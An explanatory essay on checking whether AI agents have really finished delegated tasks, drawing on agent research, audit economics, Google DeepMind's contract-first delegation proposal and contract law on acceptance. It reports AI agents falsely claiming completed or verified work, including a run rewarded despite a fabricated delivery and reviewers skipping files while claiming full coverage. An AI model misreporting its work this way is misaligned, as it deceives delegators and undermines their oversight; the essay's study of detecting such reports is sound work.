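# Verifying that AI agents have completed delegated work, as a condition of contract

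## What would show that a delegated task is done

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it take actions such as editing files, filling in web forms, sending messages and placing orders. People and firms now hand whole tasks to agents, and agents pass parts of those tasks to other agents. The delegator is whoever hands over the task, and the vendor is the company that supplies the agent and is the legal party to the contract. The two eventually have to settle whether the work is finished and payment is due. In contract law, "acceptance" is the step by which a customer takes work as conforming to the contract, and payment usually follows.

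Delegators usually don't watch an agent work. Software developers, for instance, give a coding agent a job and come back later to a written report, which often becomes the main account of what happened. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of 435 such reports. A delegator who wants to pay only for finished work therefore needs evidence beyond the agent's self-report.

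### Four claims inside one word

Suppose someone tells an agent to cancel forty subscriptions and confirm, and an hour later receives the message "all done." The delegator could take that message to establish any of four things.

- The report: the agent says that it cancelled all forty.
- The action: the forty services accepted the agent's cancellation requests.
- The state: none of the forty subscriptions is active, and nothing else in the accounts has changed.
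- The purpose: the delegator has stopped paying for things nobody in the house uses, and has lost nothing they wanted to keep.

An agent can pass an automatic check while falsely reporting what it did. *EnvOpt* (2026), a paper on training environments for agents, describes a task in which an agent tried to deliver a bundle of audio clips before it had permission, and the tool rejected the call. In one run the agent admitted the error. In another it wrote that it had prepared and delivered the bundle. The automatic checker gave both runs full reward because it checked only the final state and ignored the exchange between the agent and the tool.

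An accepted action can also leave the state unchanged. The IETF's *HTTP Semantics*, the standard for requests between programs and web servers, defines the reply "202 Accepted" to mean that the server has accepted the request but not finished processing it, and that the request "might or might not eventually be acted upon". A service that processes cancellations overnight could correctly send this reply and then fail to cancel anything.

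*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) describes further ways a server's reply can differ from what happened. A compound action may take effect only in part even though the status code reports success. A change may go through but not be visible immediately afterwards. Or the server may act but its reply gets lost, so the agent sees an error even though the action went through. Retrying does little harm with a cancellation, but with a payment it means paying twice. The same problem arises in physical tasks. In *RUIBench* (2026), agents controlling robots could carry out individual actions successfully and still fail the task.

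The last gap, between state and purpose, is the hardest to close. All forty subscriptions may be cancelled, but one of them may have been the storage plan that held the family photographs. In a software case described by Yang and colleagues, a user asked a coding agent to repair a database that kept reporting missing tables. The agent added code to create the tables and reported that they would now exist. It had made the edit, but the same errors came back when the user restarted the server, because the routine skipped every instruction that began with a comment, and all of them did.

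The work would have passed if the agreed test had been "the code now contains the set-up calls", but it would rightly have failed if the test had been "the server starts without missing-table errors". So the distinction between state and purpose depends on how the test is worded. The specification gap is any remaining difference between what the test requires and what the delegator wanted.

A correct final state does not show that the agent produced it. If an agent is asked to cancel forty subscriptions, three of them may have already lapsed last month. *Task-State Governance* (2026), a design for agents that work through a screen, therefore requires visible evidence that the agent made the change. If the vendor charges per cancellation, this requirement determines whether it can bill for those three. The design's verifier also confirms that protected fields still show their old values.

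### The parts of an agreement that someone can check

*When the Consumer Is an Agent* (Orzechowski, Słota and Kitowski, 2026) presents completion contracts for agents that copy and delete files across storage sites. The design has most of what a checkable agreement needs, and it also works for the subscriptions.

| Part | What it settles | For the forty subscriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Completion condition | The statement, fixed in advance, that must be true for the task to count as done | Every listed account shows as cancelled; no other account has changed |
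| Deadline | The time by which it must be true | The end of the next billing period |
| Evidence | The observations that count | The services' account pages and the card statement |
| Verifier | The person, program or model that decides | A program that can read the accounts but not alter them |
| Verdict | The answers the verifier may give | Met, not met, or impossible to tell |
| Consequence | What follows from each answer | Payment; a retry or no payment; referral to a person |

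The third verdict matters because account pages go down and recent changes take time to show. Orzechowski and colleagues record "NotDetermined" when the verifier lacks enough readable evidence, and they never count a failed attempt to read the evidence as success. If the condition becomes true after the deadline, they keep the original attempt as "Violated", though a later attempt may still succeed. A commercial contract would also have to specify who bears the cost when nobody can tell whether the task was done.

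Verifiers make two kinds of error. They can accept work that does not meet the condition (a false pass) or reject work that does (a false alarm). Many false passes happen because the condition checks too little. In an example from Mansoor and colleagues, a verifier that checks only whether an invoice record exists will approve one with the wrong amount. They point out that no program can work out the right condition from the tool call alone, so someone who knows the domain has to write it for each kind of task.

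For some tasks, nobody can write a good test of completion. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, treat verifiability as a property of the task, high for a mathematical proof and low for open-ended research. They treat subjectivity separately. Whether a logo is compelling, for example, is a matter of preference that no measurement can settle. Their solution, contract-first decomposition, is to keep splitting the work until someone can check each piece.

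The condition also determines when the vendor's responsibility ends. The survey *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes work that closes on delivery from work that stays open while other people approve it or later events test it. A job to cancel subscriptions may close the same afternoon if the condition refers to the account pages, but if it refers to the card statement, the job stays open until a month has passed without a charge.

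### Who writes, who gathers, who decides

Any such agreement can be assessed by asking who writes the completion condition, who gathers the evidence, and who decides whether the condition has been met. If the agent does all three, the agreement adds nothing to the agent's own report that the task is done.

*Finding the Right Fit* (2026) examined 45 tasks that one agent system had failed on Terminal-Bench 4, a set of tests for agents. In 35 of them the agent finished with a report, and all 35 reports stated that it had verified every requirement. The agent never saw the grader's test, so it devised its own and produced its own evidence of passing. In three cases it noticed a discrepancy but blamed something outside its work, and the grader then failed the item it had dismissed. Because the study covered only failures, the figures don't give a general rate of false reports. They do show that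 an agent's statement that it checked its work adds little evidence of completion when the agent also wrote the check.

Separating the roles takes care because evidence can look independent when it isn't. A program that reads only the agent's log still relies on what the agent chose to look at. It is safer to check the result in the place where it is supposed to end up. *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) describes a network at M.I.T. that checked data for errors on every hop between machines. Programmers assumed that this made transfers reliable, but one machine was swapping a pair of bytes about once in every million while the data sat in its memory, between checks. Over time this corrupted the source files of an operating system, and the owners ended up comparing files with old printed listings. The paper's remedy is to read the finished copy back from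 the destination disk, compute a checksum (a short number derived from the contents) and compare it with the original's.

Orzechowski and colleagues apply the same discipline to agents. An operator sets the condition before the agent receives the task, and a separate program monitors the storage service directly. The data it collects never enters the agent's working context.

Giving all three roles to the delegator creates the opposite problem. A delegator who writes the test, collects the evidence and gives the verdict can reject good work to avoid paying for it. Verification therefore needs to protect the vendor from false alarms as well as the delegator from false passes.

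### Hidden action and costly verification

Economists worked on this problem long before AI agents existed. They call anyone who acts for someone else an "agent". Here the nearest match is usually the vendor, which collects the fee and chooses how capable a model to run. The problem can arise even if the software has no hidden agenda. Tomašev and colleagues think most present-day AI agents arguably have none, but they note that a system trained on an imperfect objective may exploit loopholes in that objective.

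In *Moral hazard and observability*, Holmstrom (1979) analyzes hidden action, in which one party works and the other cannot see the work. A contract cannot depend on what only the worker can observe, so pay has to depend on results and other signals. In his example, a repairman's effort determines how long a machine is likely to run, but the owner sees only the breakdown, which may be bad luck. If the owner can find out whether the repairman controlled the part that failed, the two can write a better contract that pays him more when he did not.

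Holmstrom showed that, leaving aside the cost of getting it, a signal is worth using, however noisy, if it carries information about the action beyond what the result already reveals, and is worthless otherwise. If an agent reports "done" whatever it did, its report adds no information about the action, so making payment depend on that report does not help the delegator.

Holmstrom assumes that both sides can at least see the result. With forty subscriptions, or a large body of code, the delegator often can't see even that without paying for an inspection. Townsend's *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (1979) analyses this case. Only the firm knows how much its project earned, unless someone pays for an audit. If audits follow a fixed rule, the best contract resembles ordinary debt. The firm pays a set sum and is audited only when it declares that it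 cannot pay.

The audit targets the report that would save the firm money. In delegated work, the agent profits by reporting that the task is done, so that is the report to check. An agent that admits failure gives up the fee, so its report needs much less scrutiny.

Townsend then improves on his rule by making audits less than certain, which can still keep the firm honest and saves some of the cost. He cites the irregular timing of government bank audits as a real example.

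### When a check pays for itself

Both ideas turn into arithmetic that a delegator can do. Take first the decision whether to check a task that the agent reports as complete. Checking pays when

q·d·L > c + (1 − q)·a·K

Here q is the chance that the completion is false, d is the share of false completions that the check catches, and L is the loss that catching one prevents. The term c is the cost of the check, a is the rate at which it wrongly rejects finished work, and K is the cost of each wrongful rejection.

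Suppose 5% of the tasks an agent reports as complete are not, and a check catches 90% of these. A missed failure costs $200, about the same as a year of a forgotten $17-a-month subscription. The check costs $2 per task and wrongly rejects one finished task in ten, which costs $10 in argument and rework each time. The expected saving per task is 0.05 × 0.9 × $200 = $9, and the expected cost is $2 + 0.95 × 0.1 × $10 = $2.95, so the delegator gains about $6 a task by checking.

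The conclusion holds even if those guesses are off by a fair amount. With the other figures held fixed, checking is no longer worthwhile when fewer than about 1.7% of completions are false, or when a failure costs less than about $66. The same is true when the check catches fewer than three in ten false completions, which is a real risk for any check that relies on the agent's own account. For very small jobs, the overhead outweighs the benefit, so Tomašev and colleagues propose a floor below which simple, low-stakes tasks skip the formal process. Estimating q is difficult because a delegator who never checks has no way to learn it.

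### How often to audit

The other calculation concerns a vendor that might claim a fee it knows it hasn't earned. Let g be the fee, F the penalty on top of losing it, p the share of claims the delegator audits at random, and d again the chance that an audit detects a false claim. The vendor keeps g with probability 1 − p·d and pays F with probability p·d. Lying loses money on average when

p·d > g/(g + F)

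With a fee of $1 and a penalty of $24, the right side is 1/25, or 4%. If audits detect 80% of false claims, the delegator has to audit just over 5% of tasks. At $2 an audit, this costs about ten cents per task, compared with $2 per task for auditing everything. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) derives a condition of the same form for AI systems that submit their reasoning for audit. It adds a term for the difference in effort between preparing a misleading report and an honest one, so the audit rate has to rise if lying also saves work.

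The required audit rate depends mainly on the penalty. Holmstrom remarks in a footnote that if a check reveals the action exactly and penalties can be high enough, an arbitrarily low chance of checking is enough. But if the vendor risks nothing worse than a refund, F is zero, the right side equals 1, and no rate of imperfect auditing will deter the vendor. With a penalty of $4, the delegator has to audit a quarter of all claims.

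In *Optimal Regulation and Information Institutions with Hidden Network Equilibria* (2026), the same kind of result depends on fines that someone can enforce and collect, and on a commitment to the audit rate in advance. Without that commitment, the delegator would be tempted to stop paying for audits once every vendor reports honestly, because the audits would find nothing.

Too much auditing can do harm, because audits sometimes raise false alarms. In the model of *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026), accuracy peaks at exactly the audit rate that deters cheating. Beyond that rate, extra audits catch only honest applicants. On the figures above, if an audit wrongly rejects one honest claim in ten, a vendor under a 5% audit rate loses an average of 12.5 cents of each honestly earned dollar. Above a 40% rate, the average loss exceeds the dollar earned, and an honest vendor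 would do better to leave.

Random audits also do little about honest mistakes. At a 5% audit rate and 80% detection, they catch only 4% of false completions. That is enough to make lying unprofitable, and it gives the vendor some reason to fix an unreliable agent. But it does not help a delegator who has just lost $200 to an agent's honest mistake, and who therefore still has reason to check every task.

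## Google DeepMind's proposal to delegate only checkable work

A delegator who has reason to check every task could also refuse to delegate any task that nobody can check. Tomašev and colleagues base a framework on this rule, which Google DeepMind published in February 2026 as a design for markets in which agents hire other agents, and sometimes people. They call verifiable completion the framework's "contractual cornerstone", because payment, the agent's reputation and liability for later faults all depend on when a verifier passes the work.

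Most existing software for connecting agents lacks this step. Under A2A, Google's protocol for passing tasks between agents, a delegator accepts a task as complete once the receiving agent marks it complete. Tomašev and colleagues suggest adding a field to each A2A task where the delegator would list the evidence it requires, such as a signed log of software tests. An agent that cannot supply the evidence would have to decline the job before work begins.

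### Splitting until each part has a check

Contract-first decomposition takes place before anyone starts work:

1. The delegator describes the result it wants and asks whether an available verifier could recognise that result at a reasonable cost.
2. If the answer is yes, the task can go out as a single contract.
3. If the result is too subjective, costly or complex to verify, the delegator splits the task and asks the same question about each part.
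4. Splitting stops when every part matches a check that someone can actually run, such as an automatic software test or a formal proof.
5. The delegator may draw up several plans of this kind, collect estimates of cost, time and chance of success, and keep the losing plans in reserve.

Moving a firm's customer records from an old database to a new one splits well. Nobody can inspect millions of records by eye, but a program can check each of these parts:

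| Part | Completion condition | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Export | The export file contains every record in the old database | Compare record counts and identifiers |
| Conversion | Dates, currencies and balances keep their values in the new format | Convert test records with known answers; compare account totals |
| Loading | The new database contains exactly the converted records | Read the records back and compare checksums |
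| Access | Staff can open the records they could open before, and no others | Try permitted and forbidden requests for each role |
| Switch-over | The firm's applications work on the new database at normal load | Replay a busy day's traffic |

The order of the checks matters too, so the delegator should test the conversion before anyone loads the converted records. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) studied coding agents that received chains of requests, each building on the last. Agents failed the next request far more often when they were building on an undetected mistake, but work repaired in time was as reliable as work that had never been wrong. Some false alarms are tolerable. When the researchers randomly rejected one in ten correct submissions, completion fell by at most two percentage points, although rejecting half of them removed most of the benefit of checking.

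### Work that resists splitting

Suppose a maker of heat pumps asks an agent whether to start selling in Poland. The delegator can split off the size of the market, rivals' prices, the safety rules and the cost of a warehouse, and someone can check each of these against a source. That leaves the judgement that these facts justify going ahead. Splitting that again produces a list of assumptions and a spreadsheet. A program can confirm that the spreadsheet adds up, but not that the assumptions are sensible or that the agent has considered everything important. Waiting to see how the venture turns out takes years and still wouldn't show whether the advice was good, because good advice can lead to a loss, just as Holmstrom's well-maintained machine can break down.

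Applied strictly, the rule would forbid the firm from delegating this question at all. Tomašev and colleagues let the delegator assign some parts to people. Tomasev and Yadav (2026) concede in *How agents can delegate better*, a follow-up for Google Cloud's customers, that a plan in which everything can be reliably graded "may not always be possible to achieve". They would send the parts that can't be reliably graded to human experts, and they see some value in identifying these parts, because human time is best spent on them. This approach guarantees less than delegating only checkable work, but it is probably more useful.

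Li, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *DelegateEval*, apply contract-first decomposition to platforms where individuals offer an agent's services to clients. In one example, a study of the global market for new energy vehicles, they fix the cutoff date, the range of sources and the client's questions in advance, then split the study into an inventory of policies, tables of companies and products, a comparison of forecasts, and a synthesis. Programs check the arithmetic and look for missing fields, while independent reviewers decide whether the sources support the conclusions. The evaluator sets the reviewers' qualifications and scoring criteria beforehand. If the result is still hard to judge, the evaluator may bring in a suitable expert or leave acceptance pending, but may not lower the requirements partway through.

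### When every part passes and the whole fails

Li and colleagues also require someone to judge the complete deliverable against the original task, which is easy to overlook once the task has been split. In the heat pump example, suppose one agent correctly reports that Polish customers buy 200,000 heat pumps a year, and another correctly reports that the type this firm makes sells for €9,000. Multiplying the two gives a market of €1.8 billion. But if only 60,000 of those pumps are of the firm's type, its market is €540 million. Checking each figure against its source would not reveal the error, and neither agent was responsible for making sure that the two figures described the same product.

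Small chances of error also add up across the parts of a job. Suppose a job has twenty parts, and each has a 2% chance of containing a fault that its check missed. If the faults are independent, the chance that all twenty parts are free of such faults is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%.

In April 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers' data to a new platform built by the IT subsidiaries of its Spanish parent, Sabadell. According to the Bank of England, the data "migrated successfully", but the platform immediately broke down, disrupting branch, telephone, online and mobile banking. TSB did not return to normal until December. It paid £32.7 million in redress, and regulators fined it £48.65 million. No AI agents took part, but a completion condition that covered only the data would have missed the platform's failure. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2023) to the bank's former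 chief information officer traces the failures mainly to configuration, capacity and coding. Capacity problems in particular may not appear until the whole system is running under load, so the switch-over test is the most important one in the table above.

The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) found no study with a general method for verifying an arbitrary system of agents from its separately verified parts. Checking the parts separately can miss failures, such as collusion and cascading errors, that arise only when the agents interact. This is a serious difficulty for contract-first decomposition, because the delegator splits up a task that is too hard to check as a whole but must still check the whole at the end.

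### Four ways to check a part

Tomašev and colleagues describe four kinds of verification. The simplest is direct inspection, where the delegator examines the result, for example by running tests on delivered code. This works only if the delegator has the access, tools and skill to do this.

A delegator without these can pay for a third-party audit by a specialised agent, a certified human expert or a panel. This may be the only realistic option for the Polish recommendation. The auditor's independence then matters a great deal, and it is weaker if the vendor both picks and pays the auditor.

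The agent can supply a cryptographic proof, which is mathematical evidence that a particular program ran correctly on a particular input. The proof can keep the data private if necessary, but it does not show that the program was the right one to run.

The last method is consensus among rewarded verifiers. Several agents judge the result, and those who give the majority answer share a reward. The idea is that verifiers who cannot coordinate will expect one another to tell the truth, so each does best by telling it. If three verifiers are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 90% of the time. But if all three run on the same model and make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 80% of the time. The reward can also discourage careful work, since a verifier who finds a subtle flaw that the others will probably miss loses the reward by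 reporting it.

### What a completion certificate proves

When the work passes, the delegator gives the agent a signed digital certificate stating that it completed a given task on a given date to a given specification. The agent can show its certificates to later delegators, who may then monitor it less closely. Tomašev and colleagues point out that an agent could build a good record by accepting only easy jobs. One of their remedies is to tie each certificate to a particular skill.

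A signature shows who issued the certificate and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the certificate is true. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) makes the same distinction about its own signed records. They help an investigator establish which company's system released an exact output and whether the company that delegated the work had authorised the hand-off, but they are "not claims about agent behavior". A completion certificate does make a claim about the work, and that claim is only as reliable as the specification and the check behind it. A certificate for the data migration could be genuine even if the verifier had only counted the records. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) therefore recommends that verification claims state what the verifier checked and where.

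Accurate certificates would help in choosing agents. Prakash (2026), in *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing*, simulated ten agents, three of which exaggerated their own quality. Choosing the agent with the highest self-declared score produced an average quality of 0.55, against 0.68 for choosing at random, because the exaggerators won every job. Choosing by "attested" quality produced 0.95. However, the simulation used each agent's true quality as its attested score, so the result shows how much perfect certificates would help, but not how to produce them. Choosing by self-declared score did worse than choosing at random in only 10 of 36 variations of the set-up, mostly those with many exaggerators or large exaggerations.

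### Chains of agents

Certificates matter most when an agent subcontracts. Suppose delegator A hires agent B, and B passes part of the job to agent C, with whom A has no contract. Under the framework, B checks C's work, builds it into its own, and gives A the finished result along with signed records of C's part. A then checks B's own work and whether B properly verified C's. If a fault in C's work costs A money, B is liable to A even though C was at fault, and B claims against C.

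The proposal is weakest on how A can tell whether B really checked C's work. Tomašev and colleagues would have A examine the signed records and rely on a trusted third party to certify B's monitoring process. But if B signs a note saying that C finished with a quality score of 0.87, A has only B's own report of C's work. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study in which coding agents skipped files they had been asked to review in 68% of runs. In 80% of those runs, they either claimed a complete review or didn't disclose the gap. A would be safer repeating a sample of B's checks on C's output, though B may not want A to know who C is.

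TSB's migration had the same structure, with people in place of agents. The bank hired Sabadell's IT subsidiaries, together known as SABIS. SABIS relied on 85 suppliers that had no contract with TSB, but it remained contractually responsible for their work. On 4 April 2018, less than three weeks before the move, SABIS asked the four suppliers it considered critical to confirm they were ready. The next day it told TSB in writing that three had confirmed and that it expected no problem with the fourth. All but one of these statements, including SABIS's own, came with caveats about unfinished tasks or tests.

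TSB's chief information officer then told the board, in a single paragraph, that SABIS was prepared and that its confirmation could be relied on. The board papers did not include the letter. The Prudential Regulation Authority found that the officer had not verified whether SABIS had critically assessed its suppliers' statements, and fined him £81,620. A's check on B's checking therefore rested on one executive's assurance. TSB still suffered the disruption and paid the fines, even though SABIS was contractually responsible for its suppliers.

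In longer chains of delegation, the person who started the task can't be expected to audit a subcontractor five steps away. Tomašev and colleagues propose a "liability firebreak", a point set in the contract where an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down the chain or stop and ask the person for renewed authority. They want stricter firebreaks where an action cannot be undone. In a data migration, the natural place for one would be just before the final switch. After its own switch, TSB could not practically go back to its old platform.

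An agent has no money, so its acceptance of liability is worth only what its vendor or an insurer can pay. A small vendor that agreed to cover losses from a bank's migration would offer little protection. In that case, it is better for the agent to stop and ask, provided the person knows enough to give a meaningful answer.

### The cost of checking everything

Negotiating and writing a contract, and verifying the result, cost money, as does the computing the delegator uses to plan the work. These costs can exceed the value of a task that falls below what Tomašev and colleagues call the "complexity floor". The delegator may therefore skip the process for short, predictable, low-stakes tasks.

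The floor conflicts with the splitting rule because smaller parts are easier to check but less likely to be worth a contract of their own. Suppose each contract costs $4 to set up and verify. For a $500 job, a single contract costs less than 1% of the price, but splitting the job into twenty parts raises the cost to $80, and splitting it into a hundred raises it to $400. The framework gives no figures for the floor.

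Tomašev and colleagues admit that expensive verification could turn safety into a "luxury good", leaving poorer users with unchecked work. Competition could make this worse, since an agent that skips checks can offer a lower price. They propose a minimum level of reliability for every user, and compulsory checks for certain kinds of work, such as financial transactions and handling health data. Compulsory checks would stop vendors from undercutting one another by skipping them, but would also raise the price of the cheapest services.

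According to the framework, some errors also surface long after a task is marked complete. The delegator can challenge the result and put the payment at stake only during an agreed dispute period. After that, an error still lowers the agent's reputation score, but the agent may owe nothing. The lower score gives vendors a reason to fix old mistakes if they hope for years of future business, but it has little effect on those about to leave the market. Bad advice about entering Poland would almost certainly come to light too late for a refund.

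### What related designs have measured

Tomašev and colleagues report no experiment, so there is no evidence yet on how often agents can split real tasks into checkable parts, or what doing so costs. The nearest tested design appeared a month earlier. Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, define a contract as seven components:

C = (I, O, S, R, T, Φ, Ψ)

I and O specify the inputs and outputs, S lists the skills and tools the agent may use, R sets its resource budget and T its time limit. Φ contains the success criteria, and Ψ the events that end the contract regardless of success. Each criterion φᵢ has a weight wᵢ, and the contract counts as fulfilled when the weights of the satisfied criteria add up to at least a threshold θ:

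Σ wᵢ·1[φᵢ] ≥ θ

Here 1[φᵢ] equals 1 if the criterion holds and 0 otherwise. The formula makes the completion condition explicit, but success on one criterion can offset failure on another. If the five parts of the data migration each have a weight of 0.2 and the threshold is 0.8, the contract is fulfilled even if every employee can read every customer's records. Setting the threshold at 1 prevents this by making all five parts compulsory. Li and colleagues instead separate necessary conditions from preferences, so a delivery that fails a necessary condition fails overall, however high its other scores.

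Ye and Tan mainly tested whether contracts control spending. They cite a case in which two agents were stuck in a loop for eleven days and ran up a $47,000 bill. In their largest experiment, agents attempted 70 programming problems with and without a contract. The contract allowed three rounds of revision instead of six and set a budget of 50,000 tokens, the units of text that providers use to measure model usage. Average token use was 90% lower with contracts. The success rate was 52.9% with contracts and 60.0% without. This difference was not statistically significant, but 70 problems are too few to rule out a real drop in success.

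In 50 research tasks shared among three agents, the budgets never added up to more than the total allowed. But one agent used 56,000 tokens against a limit of 40,000 before the system stopped it, because the system counts a model call's tokens only after the call ends. On 50 logic puzzles, success rose from 70% to 86% when the contract allowed more time and reasoning. None of these experiments measured false passes.

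Prakash's delegation contracts have the same gap. His software automatically checks whether an agent met its deadline and stayed within budget, but no program evaluates the success criteria, which are written as ordinary text, such as "include revenue figures".

DelegateEval has no dataset or results yet, but it explains more fully than either of these designs what should happen when evidence is missing. Ye and Tan's contracts can end as fulfilled, violated, expired or terminated, with no outcome for work that nobody can assess. Li and colleagues classify work as incomplete if the agent's delivery lacks a required file. If the evaluator failed to collect a record it needed, they classify the evidence as insufficient, and the agent does not fail for that reason.

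## How contract law decides that work is complete

A court hearing a claim for payment has to find for one side, even where a verifier could answer "impossible to tell". If the evidence doesn't settle the question, the side with the burden of proof loses. Who bears that burden depends largely on whether the customer has accepted the work. Before acceptance, the supplier generally has to show that the work meets the contract, and afterwards the customer has to show that it doesn't.

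### Inspection, acceptance and revocation

The US Uniform Commercial Code sets out these steps in detail. It is a model statute, and every state except Louisiana has enacted its Article 2, which covers sales of goods. If a bakery buys an oven, for example, Section 2-513 normally lets it inspect the oven before paying. The bakery pays for the inspection, but can recover the cost from the seller if the oven doesn't conform to the contract and the bakery rejects it.

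*Section 2-606*, as the Massachusetts General Court enacted it, lists three ways a buyer can accept goods. After a reasonable chance to inspect, the bakery can tell the seller that the oven conforms to the contract, or that it will keep the oven anyway. It can fail to reject the oven after having that chance, so a buyer who neither inspects nor complains eventually accepts. Or it can act as the owner, for instance by selling the oven to someone else.

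Under section 2-607, a bakery that has accepted the oven must pay the contract price and can no longer reject it. The bakery can still claim damages for a defect, but it must prove the defect. It must also notify the seller within a reasonable time after it discovers the defect or should have discovered it. Otherwise it loses any remedy.

Suppose the thermostat fails only after six hours of continuous use, which no ordinary inspection would reveal. The Massachusetts General Court's *Section 2-608* lets a buyer revoke acceptance if the defect substantially reduces the value of the goods to that buyer and the buyer had a good reason for accepting them, such as the difficulty of discovering the defect or reasonable reliance on the seller's assurances. The buyer must also act within a reasonable time. Under Public.Law's *N.Y. Uniform Commercial Code Law Section 2-608*, revocation takes effect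 only when the buyer notifies the seller, and then gives the buyer the same rights as rejection.

The rule about assurances could matter a great deal for AI agents, because even an unreliable report may be good evidence of why the delegator accepted the work. A delegator who accepted because the agent reported that every test had passed could argue that the report was the vendor's assurance. The vendor could reply that relying on such reports is unreasonable, given how often Yang and colleagues found false claims in them.

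### When the work is a service

Article 2 of the Uniform Commercial Code may not apply to an agent's work, because it covers goods, while judge-made common law generally governs services. UpCounsel, a legal-services marketplace, notes that mixed deals may need closer analysis. US courts have often treated packaged software as goods, and custom programming or hosted software as services. An agent that carries out tasks on its vendor's servers looks more like a service.

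Contract law treats nearly complete work differently for goods and services. A buyer of goods can usually reject a single delivery that departs from the contract in any respect, though the seller may get a chance to fix it. For services and building work, the common law often requires only "substantial performance". In *Jacob & Youngs v. Kent* (1921), a builder had installed the wrong brand of pipe in a country house, mostly inside finished walls. The pipe was just as good, and New York's highest court held that the owner still owed the last $3,483 of the price.

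If an agent cancels 39 of 40 subscriptions, the delegator could refuse to pay under the rule for goods. Under substantial performance, the vendor might collect its fee minus an allowance for the subscription the agent missed. A delegator who wants to pay only if all 40 are cancelled should say so in the contract.

The German Civil Code separates contracts for a result from contracts for effort. Under a contract for effort, the contractor can earn its fee without achieving the result. Under a contract for a result, payment falls due on acceptance, and the customer cannot refuse acceptance over trivial defects. If the contractor finishes the work and sets a reasonable deadline for acceptance, section 640 treats the work as accepted unless the customer refuses by then and names at least one defect. This rule binds a consumer only if the contractor warned them about the effect of silence.

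American businesses make the same choice by agreement. *Key Contract Issues in Agentic AI Implementation and Integration Deals* (2026), a guide by the law firm Mayer Brown for companies that hire someone to build and install agents, separates "assist" deals from "deliver" deals. In an assist deal, the company usually pays for time and bears the risk of overruns, while in a deliver deal it pays a fixed or milestone price for a defined result. The completion condition determines payment only in a deliver deal.

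### A software acceptance clause

Because the default rules are uncertain, software contracts usually contain their own acceptance procedure. The table shows typical terms for a firm that commissions an agent to process supplier invoices. The periods are illustrative.

| Part of the clause | Typical term | What changes with an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Test plan | The parties fix the test cases and the pass mark before delivery | The agent may handle the same invoice differently twice, so one pass proves little |
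| Test period | The customer has 30 days from the vendor's notice of completion | An agent may send that notice itself, whether or not the work is ready |
| Deemed acceptance | Silence until the period ends counts as acceptance | Agents can deliver faster than people can review |
| Rejection | The customer lists the failed tests in writing | The customer may need the agent's logs to describe the failure |
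| Cure | The vendor has 15 days to repair; after two failed attempts the customer may cancel and recover the fee | A new model or new instructions can break cases that passed before, so the whole test has to run again |
| Warranty | The vendor repairs hidden defects for 90 days after acceptance | A model update can introduce defects after acceptance |

Deemed acceptance protects vendors from customers who use the work but never approve it. Billing for customer-service agents treats silence the same way. Accepting work by silence becomes risky when the volume is high. Suppose an agent processes 200 invoices a day and each takes ten minutes to review. One reviewer working seven hours can check 42, so the firm accepts the other 158 by silence. The parties could instead agree that silence counts as acceptance only for invoices that have passed an automatic check.

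Mayer Brown warns that one successful test cannot show how an agent will perform in production, and suggests measuring performance statistically on an agreed set of tasks. If the pass mark is 95%, an agent that is right 90% of the time has about a 39% chance of passing a test of 20 invoices, but only a 6% chance of passing a test of 100. The larger test can still be unfair to the vendor, because an agent that is right exactly 95% of the time will fail it 38% of the time. A vendor that promises 95% therefore needs an agent that does noticeably better than that.

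The test plan should also cover what the agent must refuse to do. Lander & Rogers, an Australian law firm, recommends making "negative testing" a formal acceptance milestone. The customer gives the agent improper instructions and confirms, for example, that it won't delete data without direct human approval. An invoice agent could score 99% on ordinary invoices and still pay a fraudster who asked it to change a supplier's bank details.

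Vendors will also want protection if an agent misses its target because of something the customer failed to do, such as giving it access to the accounts system. Mayer Brown advises listing such dependencies in the contract. A vendor that wants to use one as an excuse should notify the customer promptly, continue the unaffected work, and show that the missing access caused the failure.

### Who answers for the agent

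The law generally does not treat an AI agent as a legal person, so a court cannot order it to pay damages. The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) took this position in its 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting, which has legal force only where a state enacts it. In the accompanying guide, UNCITRAL (2025) calls automated systems "tools with no independent will or legal personality".

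Article 7 of the Model Law attributes an agent's actions by whatever procedure the parties have agreed on. If they haven't agreed on one, it attributes the actions to the person who uses the system to carry them out, even if the outcome was unexpected. Attribution only identifies the person behind the action, and other law determines what that person owes. According to the guide, using an automated system doesn't excuse a party from the consequences of failing to perform a contract.

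Suppose the subscription agent cancels the storage plan that holds the family photographs. Between the delegator and the storage company, the delegator is the user, so the cancellation counts as the delegator's own. An optional provision, Article 8, would let the delegator disown it only if the delegator could not reasonably have expected the cancellation and the storage company knew, or should have known, that the delegator did not expect it. A routine cancellation request would give the company no reason to suspect anything. The delegator may have a claim against the agent's vendor, but the Model Law leaves that to their contract and other law.

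When a vendor promises a service and uses its own agent to provide it, the vendor is the user, and unfinished work is the vendor's breach. A penalty can affect the agent only through the vendor's decisions, such as testing the agent better or choosing a more capable model.

Contracts often limit the penalty. Mayer Brown notes that integration agreements commonly exclude indirect losses and cap liability for other losses at an amount based on the fees. Under the earlier audit formula, random audits don't deter false claims if the cap equals the fee and a refund uses it up. Courts often refuse to apply such a cap to fraud, but the delegator would have to prove that someone at the vendor knew the claim was false, which may be difficult if the agent wrote it.

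Attribution also applies to delegators. If a firm lets its own agent approve deliveries, the lack of human review is not by itself a reason under Article 5 to deny an approval legal effect. One agent could therefore report completion, another could accept the work, and the firm could owe payment before any person had looked at it.

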